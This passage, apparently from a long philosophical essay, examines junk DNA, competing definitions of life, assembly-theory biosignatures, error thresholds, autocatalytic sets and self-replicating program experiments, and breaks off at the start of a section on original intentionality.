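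ENCODE's criterion for function was looser than Cummins's, although people often describe this as a dispute between Cummins and the selected-effect theorists. For Cummins, a part has to contribute to some capacity of a larger system. RNA that a cell makes and immediately breaks down may not contribute to any capacity that a biologist wants to explain. *On causal roles and selected effects* also finds a logical mistake, the inference that whatever is active must be a working gene because working genes are usually active.

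ENCODE's results also raised a factual question, because they led to news reports that junk DNA had been disproved. If most of the activity is noise, DNA with no history of use in human cells should be active in them too. A test described at the Lorne Genome Conference (2026) used human cells containing about 40% of the genome of thale cress, a small plant. Almost none of that DNA can have been selected for its effects in a human cell. Laurence Moran, a biochemist who has long defended junk DNA, took the results as support for it in the blog post *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025).

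*Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, also from 2026, reached a conclusion less favourable to the idea of junk DNA. According to Cai (2026) in *"Dark" or "Junk"?*, the study used a machine-learning model to predict how often cells would start copying DNA into RNA if the human genome were reversed or shuffled. The real genome was more active than these baselines, which suggests that not all the activity is chance. But the extra activity may not help us. Much of our DNA comes from *transposable elements*, sequences that spread by copying themselves around the genome, and some of them carry their own promoters. Selection may have favoured those promoters because they helped the elements spread, rather than because they did anything for the body.

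Many geneticists now assume that a stretch of DNA is junk until someone demonstrates that it has a function. *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes this assumption as a null hypothesis. It is a sensible rule for research, but it will miss some functions, especially new ones. For example, one of the mutations that let adults digest milk changes a single letter of non-coding DNA. It spread within roughly the last 10,000 years, too recently for a comparison between humans and other mammals to reveal what it does.

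## Is there a line between living and non-living things?

On most theories, a receptor has a function because of what it does, or once did, for living things. But biologists disagree about what makes a thing living, and have published more than 100 definitions. Koh and Ling (2013), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, describe a microbiology course in which 79% of students changed their minds after debating whether viruses are alive, compared with only 25% when the topic was childhood immunisation.

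### Three definitions

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked in 1944 how living things avoid the inert state into which other matter soon decays. He answered that they metabolize, by eating, drinking and breathing. On this view, a thing is alive if it takes in matter and energy and uses them to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings. But Rennard (2004) points out in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* that a candle flame does this too.

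In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a stricter condition, *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps remaking its own components and its own boundary. In a cell, for example, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together. It can be hard to tell which systems meet the condition. Rennard thinks that the rolling currents in a liquid heated from below are autopoietic, though plainly lifeless. In *Life as Plasmas* (2026), Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues say that these currents lack the necessary closed loop.

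*Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (2026) quotes NASA's working definition of life as "a self-sustaining system capable of Darwinian evolution". An older version reads "chemical system", which excludes computer programs.

The three definitions give different results for some awkward cases:

| Case | Metabolism | Self-production | Self-sustaining and able to evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Alive | Probably not alive | Not alive |
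| Growing crystal | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive |
| Virus outside a cell | Not alive | Not alive | Unclear: it evolves but needs a host |
| Mule | Alive | Alive | Not alive by itself: it is sterile |
| Dormant spore | Barely alive, if at all | Unclear: the processes have paused | Unclear: its lineage evolves but it is inactive |

Even crystals are not an entirely clear case. They normally grow without passing on any improvement, but the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that patterns of defects in minerals were the first genes. If he was right, some crystals could evolve.

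A single rabbit fails NASA's definition of life just as a sterile mule does, because only populations evolve. The philosopher Mark Bedau therefore held that an adapting population is alive in the primary sense, and that its members are alive because of how they are related to it. On this view, mules and spores count as alive because of their relation to such populations. Rennard finds it hard to accept that life belongs mainly to populations, and adds that if a species stopped adapting for a long time, its members would still be alive.

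Viruses evolve, so they count as alive under NASA's definition if something that needs a host can be self-sustaining. Tapeworms also need hosts, and nobody doubts that they are alive. The biologist Patrick Forterre argues that a virus turns the cell it infects into a viral organism. Koh and Ling accept his argument and apply the same reasoning to computers, concluding that computer viruses are alive. Many people would see that conclusion as a reason to doubt the argument.

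Self-maintenance and heredity may each occur without the other. According to Hinrichs and colleagues, some plasmas (gases of electrically charged particles) meet every condition for minimal physical self-maintenance but have no heredity, while a population of self-copying computer programs has heredity but does not physically maintain itself. This makes it more plausible that life is one of Boyd's clusters, with no single underlying property.

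### Could life come in degrees?

The French physician Stéphane Leduc thought there was no line between living and non-living things. In the early twentieth century he put crystals of metal salts into solutions such as sodium silicate. As Clément (2015) explains in *Stéphane Leduc and the vital exception in the Life Sciences*, a membrane formed around the crystal, water flowed in by osmosis until the membrane burst, and a new membrane formed around the salt that escaped. As this repeated, the crystal grew into shapes resembling plants, fungi and shells. Leduc claimed that nutrition, growth and even reproduction were not unique to life, and wrote in 1911 that the passage from animate to inanimate is "gradual and insensible".

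The biochemist Alexander Oparin later said that Leduc's growths resembled organisms only as a marble statue resembles a person. Leduc also concluded too quickly that there is no line just because we cannot find one. An epistemicist would say that there is a line but we cannot find it. Leduc's research method is easier to defend, since it required him to reproduce one living process at a time outside any organism and so learn which processes need special conditions.

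Haghnejae Azar (2022), in *The Quest for the Definition of Life*, goes further than Leduc and argues that because life has no definite starting moment, no features fully distinguish living things from non-living ones. This is the same mistake as denying that yellow differs from green. Rennard objects to comparisons with colours because people divide colours up arbitrarily. This is a fair warning, since such a comparison cannot show that life is a natural category.

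In 2010 the chemists Gilles Bruylants, Kristin Bartik and Jacques Reisse proposed describing degrees of life with fuzzy logic, in which a thing can belong to a category to any degree from 0 to 1. Applying this requires scoring each relevant property and choosing a rule for combining the scores. Suppose we score only metabolism and the ability to reproduce, with a host's help if necessary. A mule gets 1 and 0, and a virus gets 0 and 1. Averaging the scores makes both alive to degree 0.5, although they have neither property in common, while taking the lower score makes neither alive at all. The separate scores are more informative than either combined score because they show which property each one has.

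Martinez-Saito (2025), in *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter*, proposes measuring "lifeness" instead:

L = t × I

Here t is how long a thing lasts and I is the amount of information needed to describe its structure. Martinez-Saito calculated lifeness for clusters of particles in 41 simulated worlds, so the measure is at least usable. But a very long lifespan can make up for a simple structure. If a bacterium takes ten million bits to describe and divides after 20 minutes, while a crystal takes 10,000 bits and lasts a million years, the crystal's lifeness is about 26 million times the bacterium's. Martinez-Saito regards stones as long-lived but too simple to be lifelike, but multiplying the two quantities does not ensure that they get a low score.

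Martinez-Saito also compares life to a phase of matter. We can tell a bucket of water from a cloud of steam, but a single molecule of H₂O is neither liquid nor gas. Similarly, a horse is clearly alive or dead, but there may be no answer for something as small as a virus. On this view, we would measure how large a system must be before the distinction applies. The comparison fits poorly with the lifeness score, though, because a lone water molecule is not slightly liquid. If life is like a phase, very small things may be neither alive nor dead, rather than slightly alive.

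### Is it a mistake to define life?

In 2002 the philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba compared defining life today with defining water before modern chemistry. People could have defined water as a clear liquid that dissolves things, but that also describes nitric acid, which alchemists called *aqua fortis*, or strong water. It took a theory of molecules, rather than more thought about the word, to reveal that water is H₂O. Cleland and Chyba thought that we need a comparable theory of life before we can define it.

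Such a theory is hard to build because all known organisms share an ancestor. They use nearly the same genetic code, for example, but this could be an accident they inherited from that ancestor. A second, independent example of life would help us tell such accidents from what life requires.

The comparison with water assumes that life has an underlying nature to discover. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Rennard quotes, allowed that "life" might instead refer to "a rag-bag of items with no fundamental unity". If so, waiting for a theory would not produce a definition either.

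Edouard Machery argued in 2012 that defining life is either impossible or pointless. A definition of the everyday concept will fail, because people do not use a set of necessary and sufficient conditions to sort things into living and non-living. If we want a scientific definition, evolutionary biologists, biochemists and astrobiologists will want different ones, and nothing makes one of these the right one. Each field can still define life for its own purposes, since Machery's argument counts only against looking for a definition that serves them all.

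Szostak's claim that origin-of-life researchers don't need a definition of life has met more direct resistance. *Origin of Life* says that life began when Darwinian evolution began, and calls this a "point of no return". Before heredity, a stable combination of molecules that formed by chance was no more likely to form again, whereas afterwards successful combinations became more common. This is a good reason to study how heredity began, but Szostak could agree and still see no need to call it the start of life.

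### Searching without a definition

People who look for life on other planets have a stronger case for needing a criterion. *A Terminology and Quantitative Framework for Assessing the Habitability* (2025) summarises Harrison Smith and Cole Mathis's argument that, without a clear definition of life or well-defined hypotheses about living planets, researchers don't know what to look for and their missions cannot justify the cost.

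A definition of life would not be enough to tell whether something is alive. In 1976 the Viking landers added radioactive nutrients to Martian soil, and the soil released radioactive gas, as it would if microbes were feeding. Another instrument failed to find the organic molecules that scientists expected. The results remained ambiguous largely because nobody knew how lifeless Martian soil would react to the nutrients. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) describes a long history of signs that were thought to be unique to life until scientists found other explanations for them.

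A mission therefore needs an observable sign that lifeless chemistry does not produce. The ability to evolve is a poor candidate, since it is unclear how a probe could test for it. In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) proposed looking for many copies of complicated molecules.

### Counting the steps

*Assembly theory* measures a molecule's complexity by its *assembly index*, the smallest number of steps needed to build it by joining pieces together. The basic pieces are chemical bonds, and hydrogen atoms are ignored. Anything already built can be used again at no extra cost. Cyclopentane, a ring of five carbon atoms with five bonds between them, takes three steps:

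1. Join two bonds to make a chain of two.
2. Join two of these chains to make a chain of four.
3. Add one more bond to close the ring.

Its index is therefore 3. Adding the bonds one at a time would have taken four steps. The index counts steps in an idealised construction, so a molecule with a low index may still be hard to make in a laboratory.

Each extra step greatly increases the number of molecules that could have formed instead. In a simulation of random assembly, Marshall and colleagues found that the chance of making a particular molecule fell to about one in 10²³ somewhere between 15 and 20 steps. One complicated molecule might still form by luck, so the number of copies matters too. Walker (2026), in *Metrology of Complexity*, gives a formula for the total assembly of a sample:

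A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

For each kind of molecule, aᵢ is the assembly index and nᵢ is the number of copies. N is the total number of molecules. A molecule with only one copy adds nothing, and each extra assembly step multiplies a molecule's contribution by about 2.7.

To test the idea, Marshall and colleagues used a mass spectrometer, which can break up one kind of molecule and weigh the fragments. Among more than 100 known molecules, those with a higher index produced more distinct fragments, with a correlation of 0.89, so the researchers could estimate an unknown molecule's index by counting its fragments. They tested bacteria, yeast, beer, whisky, coal, granite, a meteorite and mixtures from origin-of-life experiments. For some samples, they did not know the origin until afterwards. Only material from living things gave values above about 15. Bay sediment and some of the whisky did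 not reach 15, so a low value does not rule out life.

### The dispute over 15

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, looked for complicated structures that form without organisms. They calculated assembly indices for clusters of atoms that are thought to assemble in water before becoming part of rare minerals. A cage of uranium, carbon and oxygen in the mineral ewingite and a cluster in ilmajokite each have an index of 18. By the older counting method that Marshall and colleagues used, their indices are 20 and 21 respectively. Oxygen from photosynthesis helped some such minerals to form on Earth, but a lifeless planet could become oxidised in other ways.

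In *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) replied that the threshold of 15 applies only to organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, and that other materials would have different thresholds. They also insisted that researchers must measure both the assembly index and the number of copies, and doubted that anyone could do so for the mineral clusters.

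Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices’*, answered that the bonds in their clusters are largely covalent, and that crystals up to a millimetre across imply at least a billion copies. They added that a test restricted to organic molecules cannot be the only basis for detecting life of any kind, which seems right. Their examples refute a universal line at 15, but not the narrower claim about organic molecules.

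The narrower claim depends on which samples people have tested. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) calls for chemists to try to make detectable amounts of molecules with an assembly index above 15 in one pot, from simple ingredients and without life. If they succeeded, the line would move. The line may also depend on the amount of material, since more molecules mean more chances for a complex one to form. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) estimates that the limit for lifeless chemistry is about 20 in a mole of material (some 10²³ molecules) and 44 for a whole planet.

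Other critics argue that the assembly index itself is a restricted form of data compression with no real advantage over existing measures (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024, *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory*). Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, give an example where the choice of measure matters. A compound found in meteorites has an assembly index of only 6, but on an older scale of complexity it scores the same as a molecule with an assembly index of 25.

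The line is also difficult to use in practice. *Elemental Stoichiometry as an Ecological Biosignature with Applications to Life Detection* (2026) reports that nearly all the molecules that planetary missions could detect fall below it. Rutter and colleagues have trained a machine-learning model to estimate the index from the simpler spectra that many probes will collect, but this does not help a probe find larger molecules.

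### Detecting life and defining it

Even a perfectly reliable line at 15 for organic molecules would not define life. Marshall and colleagues say they are looking for "evidence of what life does" and not trying to define what life is. A jar of Taxol, a cancer drug that comes from yew trees, would easily pass the test, but it is not alive. Mules, spores and viruses all contain molecules complicated enough to pass, but the test cannot settle disputes about whether they count as alive, because a mule's molecules would pass even after it died. Synthetic drugs can pass too, so a high index could also be a sign of technology.

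The test also would not tell us which proto-cell was the first to be alive. The earliest living things may have made only simple molecules, in which case they would fail it. Walker and colleagues say that selection must have operated before biological selection began. If that earlier selection could produce many copies of a complicated molecule, a planet might also pass the test before anything on it was alive.

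## Can a gradual process cross a real threshold?

Researchers chose an assembly index of 15 as a threshold for signs of life. Chemistry may also have dynamical thresholds that nobody chose, like the freezing point of water. Jeancolas, Malaterre and Nghe (2020), in *Thresholds in Origin of Life Scenarios*, find such thresholds at many stages in proposed accounts of how life began. If crossing one of them turned chemistry into life, life could have had a definite beginning even though it developed in small steps.

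### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how long a molecule such as RNA could be if nothing corrected copying mistakes. RNA is a chain of units of four kinds, which we can treat as letters. Suppose one sequence, which Eigen called the *master sequence*, makes copies faster than all the others. Let q be the probability of copying a single letter correctly and L the number of letters. A whole copy is perfect with probability qᴸ. Let σ be the number of copies the master sequence makes for each copy an average competing sequence makes.

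Most of the master's copies may contain errors, and those count as rivals. The master therefore lasts only if its perfect copies alone outnumber the copies that a rival makes:

σ × qᴸ > 1

Taking logarithms gives a maximum length, which *An exactly solved model of biological evolution* derives in the same way:

L < ln σ / (−ln q) ≈ ln σ / (1 − q)

The approximation works when the error rate, 1 − q, is small. If copying gets 1% of letters wrong, a master with σ = 10 can have at most about 2.303/0.01, or 230, letters. With σ = 2, the limit is about 0.693/0.01, or 69, letters.

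With a 1% chance of error per letter, only one copy in ten is perfect at 230 letters, which cancels out a tenfold advantage (σ = 10). Accuracy matters much more than speed here. Raising σ to 100 only doubles the maximum length, to 460 letters, but cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises it to 2,300.

One might expect a few copies of the master to survive beyond the limit, since it is still the fastest. Solé and De Domenico (2025), in *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life*, explain why this is wrong. In the notation used here, their equation for the master's share of the population is:

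share = (σqᴸ − 1) / (σ − 1)

With σ = 10 and 1% errors, the share is 89% for a sequence of 10 letters, 30% for 100 letters and 4% for 200. It is zero from 230 letters on, if we ignore the rare errors that recreate the master. The population then drifts among sequences at random, and selection can no longer preserve whatever the master encoded.

This threshold is less dramatic than its common name, "error catastrophe", suggests. The master's share shrinks gradually as sequences get longer and reaches zero at a definite length, so its graph has a kink there but no sudden drop. The two sides of the kink still differ in kind, because selection can maintain a sequence only below that length.

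### Eigen's paradox

Without proofreading, copying introduces an error about once in every 100 to 1,000 letters, according to *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026), so sequences could be at most roughly that long. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the paradox that Eigen drew from limits like this. A sequence must be long to encode enzymes that correct errors, but it cannot become that long without those enzymes.

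Jeancolas and colleagues restate the paradox as a question about a *replicase*, an RNA molecule that copies RNA, including other molecules of its own kind. Eigen's formula gives the highest error rate a replicase of a given length can tolerate, which is ln 10/200, or 1.15%, for 200 letters and a tenfold advantage. Chemistry sets the lowest error rate an RNA molecule of that length can achieve. There is no paradox if the achievable rate is below the tolerable rate at some length. Nobody has been able to check this directly, because there are about 10¹¹⁴ possible sequences of 190 letters, a typical length for a replicase made in the laboratory. As of 2020, such replicases could copy other RNA molecules as long as themselves, but not their own sequence.

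Some corrections to Eigen's model make the problem easier, and others make it harder. Eigen treated every error as a loss, but many RNA molecules still work after a letter changes. If half of all errors were harmless, the maximum length would double. However, in experiments with protein enzymes that copy RNA, errors often produce shorter molecules that the enzymes copy faster than the original. Then σ is less than 1, and no length satisfies the formula. It is unclear whether RNA replicases would have the same problem.

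In 1977, Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed a way around the length limit, the *hypercycle*, a ring of molecules in which each helps to copy the next. Each molecule could stay below the limit while the ring as a whole stored more information. Solé and De Domenico show that even a ring of two has a threshold. If one molecule copies itself at a rate of 0.3 and the other at 0.2, the faster one displaces the slower unless the rate at which they help each other is above 0.1, the difference between their copying rates.

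Hypercycles are vulnerable to parasites, molecules that benefit from the others' help but provide none. A parasite that reproduces faster than the helpful molecules will crowd them out and then die out too. Compartments limit the damage, since a parasite ruins only its own droplet, and droplets without parasites do better. Jeancolas and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which researchers sustained RNA copying despite parasites by repeatedly enclosing the molecules in temporary compartments.

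Once copying is accurate enough to sustain selection, small improvements can gradually raise the limit on genome length. *On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code* (Wolf and Koonin, 2007) describes a cycle in which slightly better copying produces more viable offspring and also allows a slightly longer genome to be copied reliably. Extra length may arise by accident, for instance when part of the genome duplicates, and the spare part can later acquire a new function, such as making copying even more accurate. Because each round raises the limit, a lineage's genome can grow far past the original limit without ever exceeding the current one.

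Wolf and Koonin regard how this cycle started as the crucial unsolved question. Even an RNA virus, which miscopies about one letter in a thousand, needs a complex protein to copy its genome, and making that protein takes machinery that is far more complex.

### When is the change sharp?

Eigen's formula assumes that one sequence replicates quickly and all the others replicate equally slowly. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) warns against applying it to other cases. In a 100-letter example of this simple case, the formula puts the threshold at an error rate of 2.27%, very close to where the calculated population changes sharply. But Solé and De Domenico point out that if many sequences work well, a population can move from one good sequence to another or spread across a group of equally good ones. Information may then disappear gradually as errors increase.

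The formula also assumes an infinite population. In a finite one, chance will eventually eliminate the master at any error rate. According to *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011), the expected time until this happens grows by several orders of magnitude once the error rate drops below the threshold. This rise is steep but has no exact starting point.

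Freezing is similar, because in the strict theory of phase transitions, a perfectly sharp change occurs only in an infinitely large system. A bucket of water contains so many molecules that the difference doesn't matter, but it could matter in a microscopic droplet on the early Earth. So a dynamical threshold can have borderline cases too.

### Sets of molecules that make one another

The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that reproduction began without accurate copying of long sequences. His proposal relies on catalysts, substances that speed up a reaction without being used up. An *autocatalytic set* is a group of molecules that catalyse one another's production.

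Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel later helped to make this idea precise. As Ameta, Matsubara and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems*, explain, the formal definition starts from a supply of simple "food" molecules and sets two conditions. Some molecule in the system must catalyse each reaction, and the reactions must be able to build every molecule from food. Suppose that the food consists of molecules *a* and *b*, and that three reactions are possible:

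1. *a* + *b* → *ab*, which *bb* catalyses
2. *a* + *a* → *aa*, which *ab* catalyses
3. *b* + *b* → *bb*, which *aa* catalyses

No molecule here copies itself, but the three products increase together. If the third reaction stopped, there would soon be no *bb* to speed up the first, then too little *ab* to speed up the second. The loop has to start without catalysts. If the reactions can happen slowly on their own, a first molecule of *ab* will eventually form.

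Kauffman argued that sets like this become almost inevitable in a sufficiently diverse mixture. He compared the mixture to buttons scattered on a floor. If we tie random pairs together with thread, at first lifting one button brings up only a few others. But once there are more than half as many threads as buttons, a giant cluster appears. With 0.6 threads per button it contains about 31% of the buttons, and with one thread per button about 80%.

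In the chemical version, the buttons are kinds of molecule and the threads are catalysed reactions. Solé and De Domenico consider chains built from two kinds of letter and at most n letters long. About (n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁺¹ reactions can join or cut these chains. If each kind of molecule has a probability p of catalysing any given reaction, the threshold is the point where the average molecule catalyses half a reaction:

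p × (n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁺¹ > 1/2

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000. With chains of up to 11 letters, there are 36,864 reactions, and the average molecule catalyses 0.37 of them. With chains of up to 12 letters, there are 81,920 reactions and the average is 0.82, so the mixture has crossed the threshold. Simulations also put the change at about 12 letters. Allowing one extra letter is a large step because it doubles the number of kinds of molecule. But a mixture limited to 11 letters would also cross the threshold if p rose only from 1 to 1.4 in 100,000.

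The mathematics is sound, but it may not describe the early Earth. Ameta and colleagues report that Kauffman's model needs far more catalysis than anyone has observed in a real system. A set must also make its members faster than it loses them to decay and side reactions. According to Jeancolas and colleagues, this requires that the fraction of each reaction that goes the right way, multiplied across all the reactions in the set, be more than one-half. If a set has three equally reliable reactions, each must go right more than 79% of the time, and with ten reactions, more than 93%.

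A set that sustains itself may be unable to evolve. Selection requires several kinds of reproducing unit, but if every molecule depends on every other, there is only one. Ameta and colleagues therefore think the number of connections has to be finely tuned, with enough for sets to form but not so many that they all merge. A mixture just past Kauffman's threshold might keep itself going, as a metabolism does, and still not meet NASA's definition of life.

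### A model with a real jump

Mathis, Bhattacharya and Walker, in *The Emergence of Life as a First-Order Phase Transition*, simulated a sealed container holding 500 molecules of each of two kinds, labelled 0 and 1. The molecules join into chains, and the chains break up again. Any chain of at least seven molecules can copy itself, at a speed that depends on the supply of free molecules and, in most versions of the simulation, on the chain's sequence.

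For a long time, most chains form one letter at a time. Then, with no change in the underlying rates, copying suddenly becomes the main source of chains and the fittest sequences become common. In the version that Mathis and colleagues studied most closely, new sequences appeared about a hundred times as fast during this transition as before it.

The waiting times fit a change that is equally likely to start at any moment. Similarly, very pure water can stay liquid below 0°C until a small crystal happens to form, and then it freezes quickly. Physicists call this kind of change *first-order*. The system can stay in either of two states for a long time but switches quickly between them, so here the graph does have a sudden jump.

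Mathis and colleagues call the two states "non-life" and "life". Chains that copy themselves exist in both, but selection determines which chains are common only in "life". Many attempts at the transition fail. When one succeeds, the chains that start it usually mix 0s and 1s, while the chains that eventually dominate in the main version each contain only 0s or only 1s. Mathis and colleagues say that they use "life" only heuristically, and that the comparison with physical phase transitions may turn out to be just a useful analogy.

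### Programs that begin to copy themselves

In that model, the researchers decided in advance which chains could copy themselves. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) did not specify this in advance. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes, in a simple language called BFF. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, or *epoch*, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and separated the halves. Some instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. There was no fitness function, meaning that nothing scored the programs or rewarded them for copying themselves.

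In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected this with a measure they called *high-order entropy*, which is the information per byte expected from how often each byte occurs, minus the size per byte after compression. Random bytes score close to zero because they barely compress. Thousands of copies of a program with varied bytes score high, since the compressor can store the program once and refer back to it.

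As a check, the researchers gave each of the roughly 8 million original bytes a unique tag that travelled with it whenever a program copied it. In a run without a takeover, the number of different tags fell slowly to about 3 million. During a takeover, the number dropped suddenly, at the same time as the entropy rose. The tags also let them trace the first self-copier in one run to a single program at epoch 2,355.

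Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers planted a self-copying program at the start. Luck in the starting programs therefore explains few of the takeovers. Turning off random mutation made little difference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

Whether takeovers occurred depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, they occurred in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. They never occurred in SUBLEQ, where the shortest self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language.

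Much of the takeover's abruptness comes from exponential growth. Each step is just one program overwriting another, but a program that doubled in number every epoch would go from one copy to half of all the programs in 16 epochs, which would look like a vertical line on a graph covering 16,000 epochs.

### Random search as a simpler explanation

In July 2026 a Google team that included two of the original researchers published a reply to their own work. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-copier directly, without waiting for it to take over. The detector runs a program beside random bytes, runs the copy that this leaves behind, and continues for five generations. The team then counted how many programs each method went through, on average, before finding a self-copier:

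| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interact, as in the original experiment | 5 million |
| New random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, using the mix of bytes that interaction produces | 1.7 million |
| New random programs, about half instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Mutating 1 byte in 200 at a time, all bytes equally likely | 950 million |
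| Mutating 1 byte in 200 at a time, with the mix that found self-copiers in 94,000 | 1.9 million |

The byte 64 helps because programs are 64 bytes long, so it makes a copy more likely to land in the right place. With it, random sampling needed about 53 times fewer programs than interaction did. (Knierim and colleagues give a factor of 25, apparently because they counted interactions, each of which tests two programs.)

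They conclude that well-tuned random mutation finds self-copiers at least as well as interaction does. The tuning matters because the people who chose the mix of bytes knew how the language worked. Without tuning, mutating 1 byte in 200 took 190 times as many programs as interaction to find one. Interaction seems to help partly by producing a better mix of bytes. But a simple rule produced an even better mix, so the experiment is weak evidence that interaction has any special creative power.

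The more important result for the question of thresholds is that the first self-copier and the takeover are separate events. Knierim and colleagues restricted how programs could combine pieces they had copied earlier. Self-copiers still appeared, in most cases only somewhat later, but did not take over. The entropy measure used in 2024 detects only takeovers, so it would miss a self-copier that appeared and then died out.

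Identifying the first self-copier also requires a cutoff. The detector counts a program as a self-copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reappear reliably, and ignores programs that copy themselves into the wrong position. One program kept 56 bytes the same from one generation to the next while gradually moving towards its own destruction. Cutoffs from about 20 upwards gave similar results, so such cases are probably rare, but they exist even in a computer where researchers can inspect every byte.

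### Many thresholds

Jeancolas and colleagues list seven thresholds that researchers have proposed for the path from chemistry to cells. Each concerns a different property:

| Threshold | What appears | What might carry a system across |
|---|---|---|
| Handedness | Molecules of only one of two mirror-image forms | A small imbalance that reactions amplify |
| Chain formation | Long molecules | Drying or freezing, which concentrates the ingredients |
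| Compartments | Droplets or membranes | A change in acidity, salt or temperature |
| Catalytic closure | An autocatalytic set | More kinds of catalyst |
| Decay | A set that outpaces its losses | More raw material |
| Error | Sequences that selection can preserve | More accurate copying, or compartments |
| "Darwinian" | Separate lineages of cells | Less exchange of genes between cells |

Where a threshold lies often depends on a system's surroundings and on which other thresholds it has crossed. For example, compartments let a population tolerate more copying errors. Some properties could have appeared in either order, and a system can later lose a property. Jeancolas and colleagues add that some transitions on the way to life may not involve thresholds.

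They suggest measuring "lifeness" as the share of a scenario's thresholds that a system has crossed. This captures the idea that life arrived in stages, but the score depends on how finely someone divides the scenario. A system that had crossed four of the seven would score 0.57. If a chemist then split one of the remaining thresholds into three, the same system would score 0.44.

### Does any threshold mark the origin of life?

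A threshold can make a vague definition more precise. Someone who thinks life is self-maintenance could date its origin to the first autocatalytic set that outpaced decay. Someone who thinks life requires Darwinian evolution could instead use the error threshold. We cannot choose between these definitions on chemical grounds alone.

Even people who agree on a definition might place the threshold at different points. For Eigen, Darwinian evolution could begin with bare molecules. The microbiologist Carl Woese put his "Darwinian threshold" much later, when early cells began to exchange genes less freely and separate lineages could form. *Constraint Closure Drove Major Transitions in the Origins of Life* describes three events that are also candidates: the formation of autocatalytic sets first of small molecules, then of polymers that carry information, and finally of replicases.

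The case for a single origin would be much stronger if many properties changed together, as they do when water freezes. The jump that Mathis and colleagues found is interesting because selection, the variety of chains and the distribution of raw materials all changed at once. If chemists found a jump like that in a real mixture, and it also brought compartments and a metabolism, most people would probably call it the origin of life. So far the evidence suggests a series of separable changes. Jeancolas and colleagues found no consensus that any complete scenario is free of impossible steps, and Asche, Bautista and colleagues (2026), in *What it takes to solve the origins of life*, still call the problem a major scientific challenge.

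Small steps can carry a system across a threshold. Wolf and Koonin follow Darwin in requiring that a complex system evolve through manageable steps, though they allow for some large mutations and for changes that spread by chance. This requirement limits the size of each change, but a small change can have a large effect, as when a slight drop in temperature freezes water.

Before heredity, though, natural selection could not favour steps towards a threshold, so something else had to push the system across. One possibility is chance. Jeancolas and colleagues estimate the wait for a first sustainable replicase as roughly:

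t ≈ 1 / (r × N × P)

Here N is the number of random chains present at any time, r is the fraction replaced each year, and P is the probability that a new chain is a suitable replicase. If such replicases are a million times rarer than we thought, a million times as many chains would compensate. Even then, the first replicase would probably need to meet a second copy of itself, or a matching strand, before copying could begin.

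A gradual change in the environment can also push a chemical system across a threshold. As a pond slowly dries out in summer, for example, its molecules could become concentrated enough for an autocatalytic set to start, and catalysts would build up. When rain refills the pond to its original volume, there may be enough catalysts to keep the reactions going, even though the water was previously too dilute for them to start.

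With a threshold like this, life could have a fairly definite starting date but no first living thing. The whole mixture crosses the threshold, and the molecule that triggers the crossing may be no different from others that formed earlier and broke up without effect.

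## Must meaning come from something that already has meaning?

Chemical systems can cross a threshold and begin to copy sequences, but it is harder to see how they could begin to carry meaning. The meanings we know best come from other meanings, since a map or a road sign is about something only because people use it that way.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains how this thought leads to a regress. The sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" is only sound or ink, and it means what it does because English speakers connect it with the thought that Elvis visited Paris. But that thought is an arrangement of neurons, which seems no better able than ink to be about Elvis. If the arrangement means something because a further mental state interprets it, then that state's meaning needs explaining too, and so on without end. So if anything has derived intentionality, it seems that something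 must have original intentionality, which does not come from anything else.

### The case for original intentionality

In the 1980s the philosophers John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske held that human thoughts have original intentionality and that the computers of the time had only derived intentionality.

Suppose someone loads an encyclopedia into a computer and adds a program that answers questions, including questions about Saturn. The answers are about Saturn only because people use the machine to learn about Saturn, even if users feel that they are talking to somebody. Dretske argued that this meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does. If all its users agreed to use "Saturn" to mean Jupiter, the machine would process its symbols exactly as before. A woman who takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining seems different, since what her belief is about helps to explain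 what she does.

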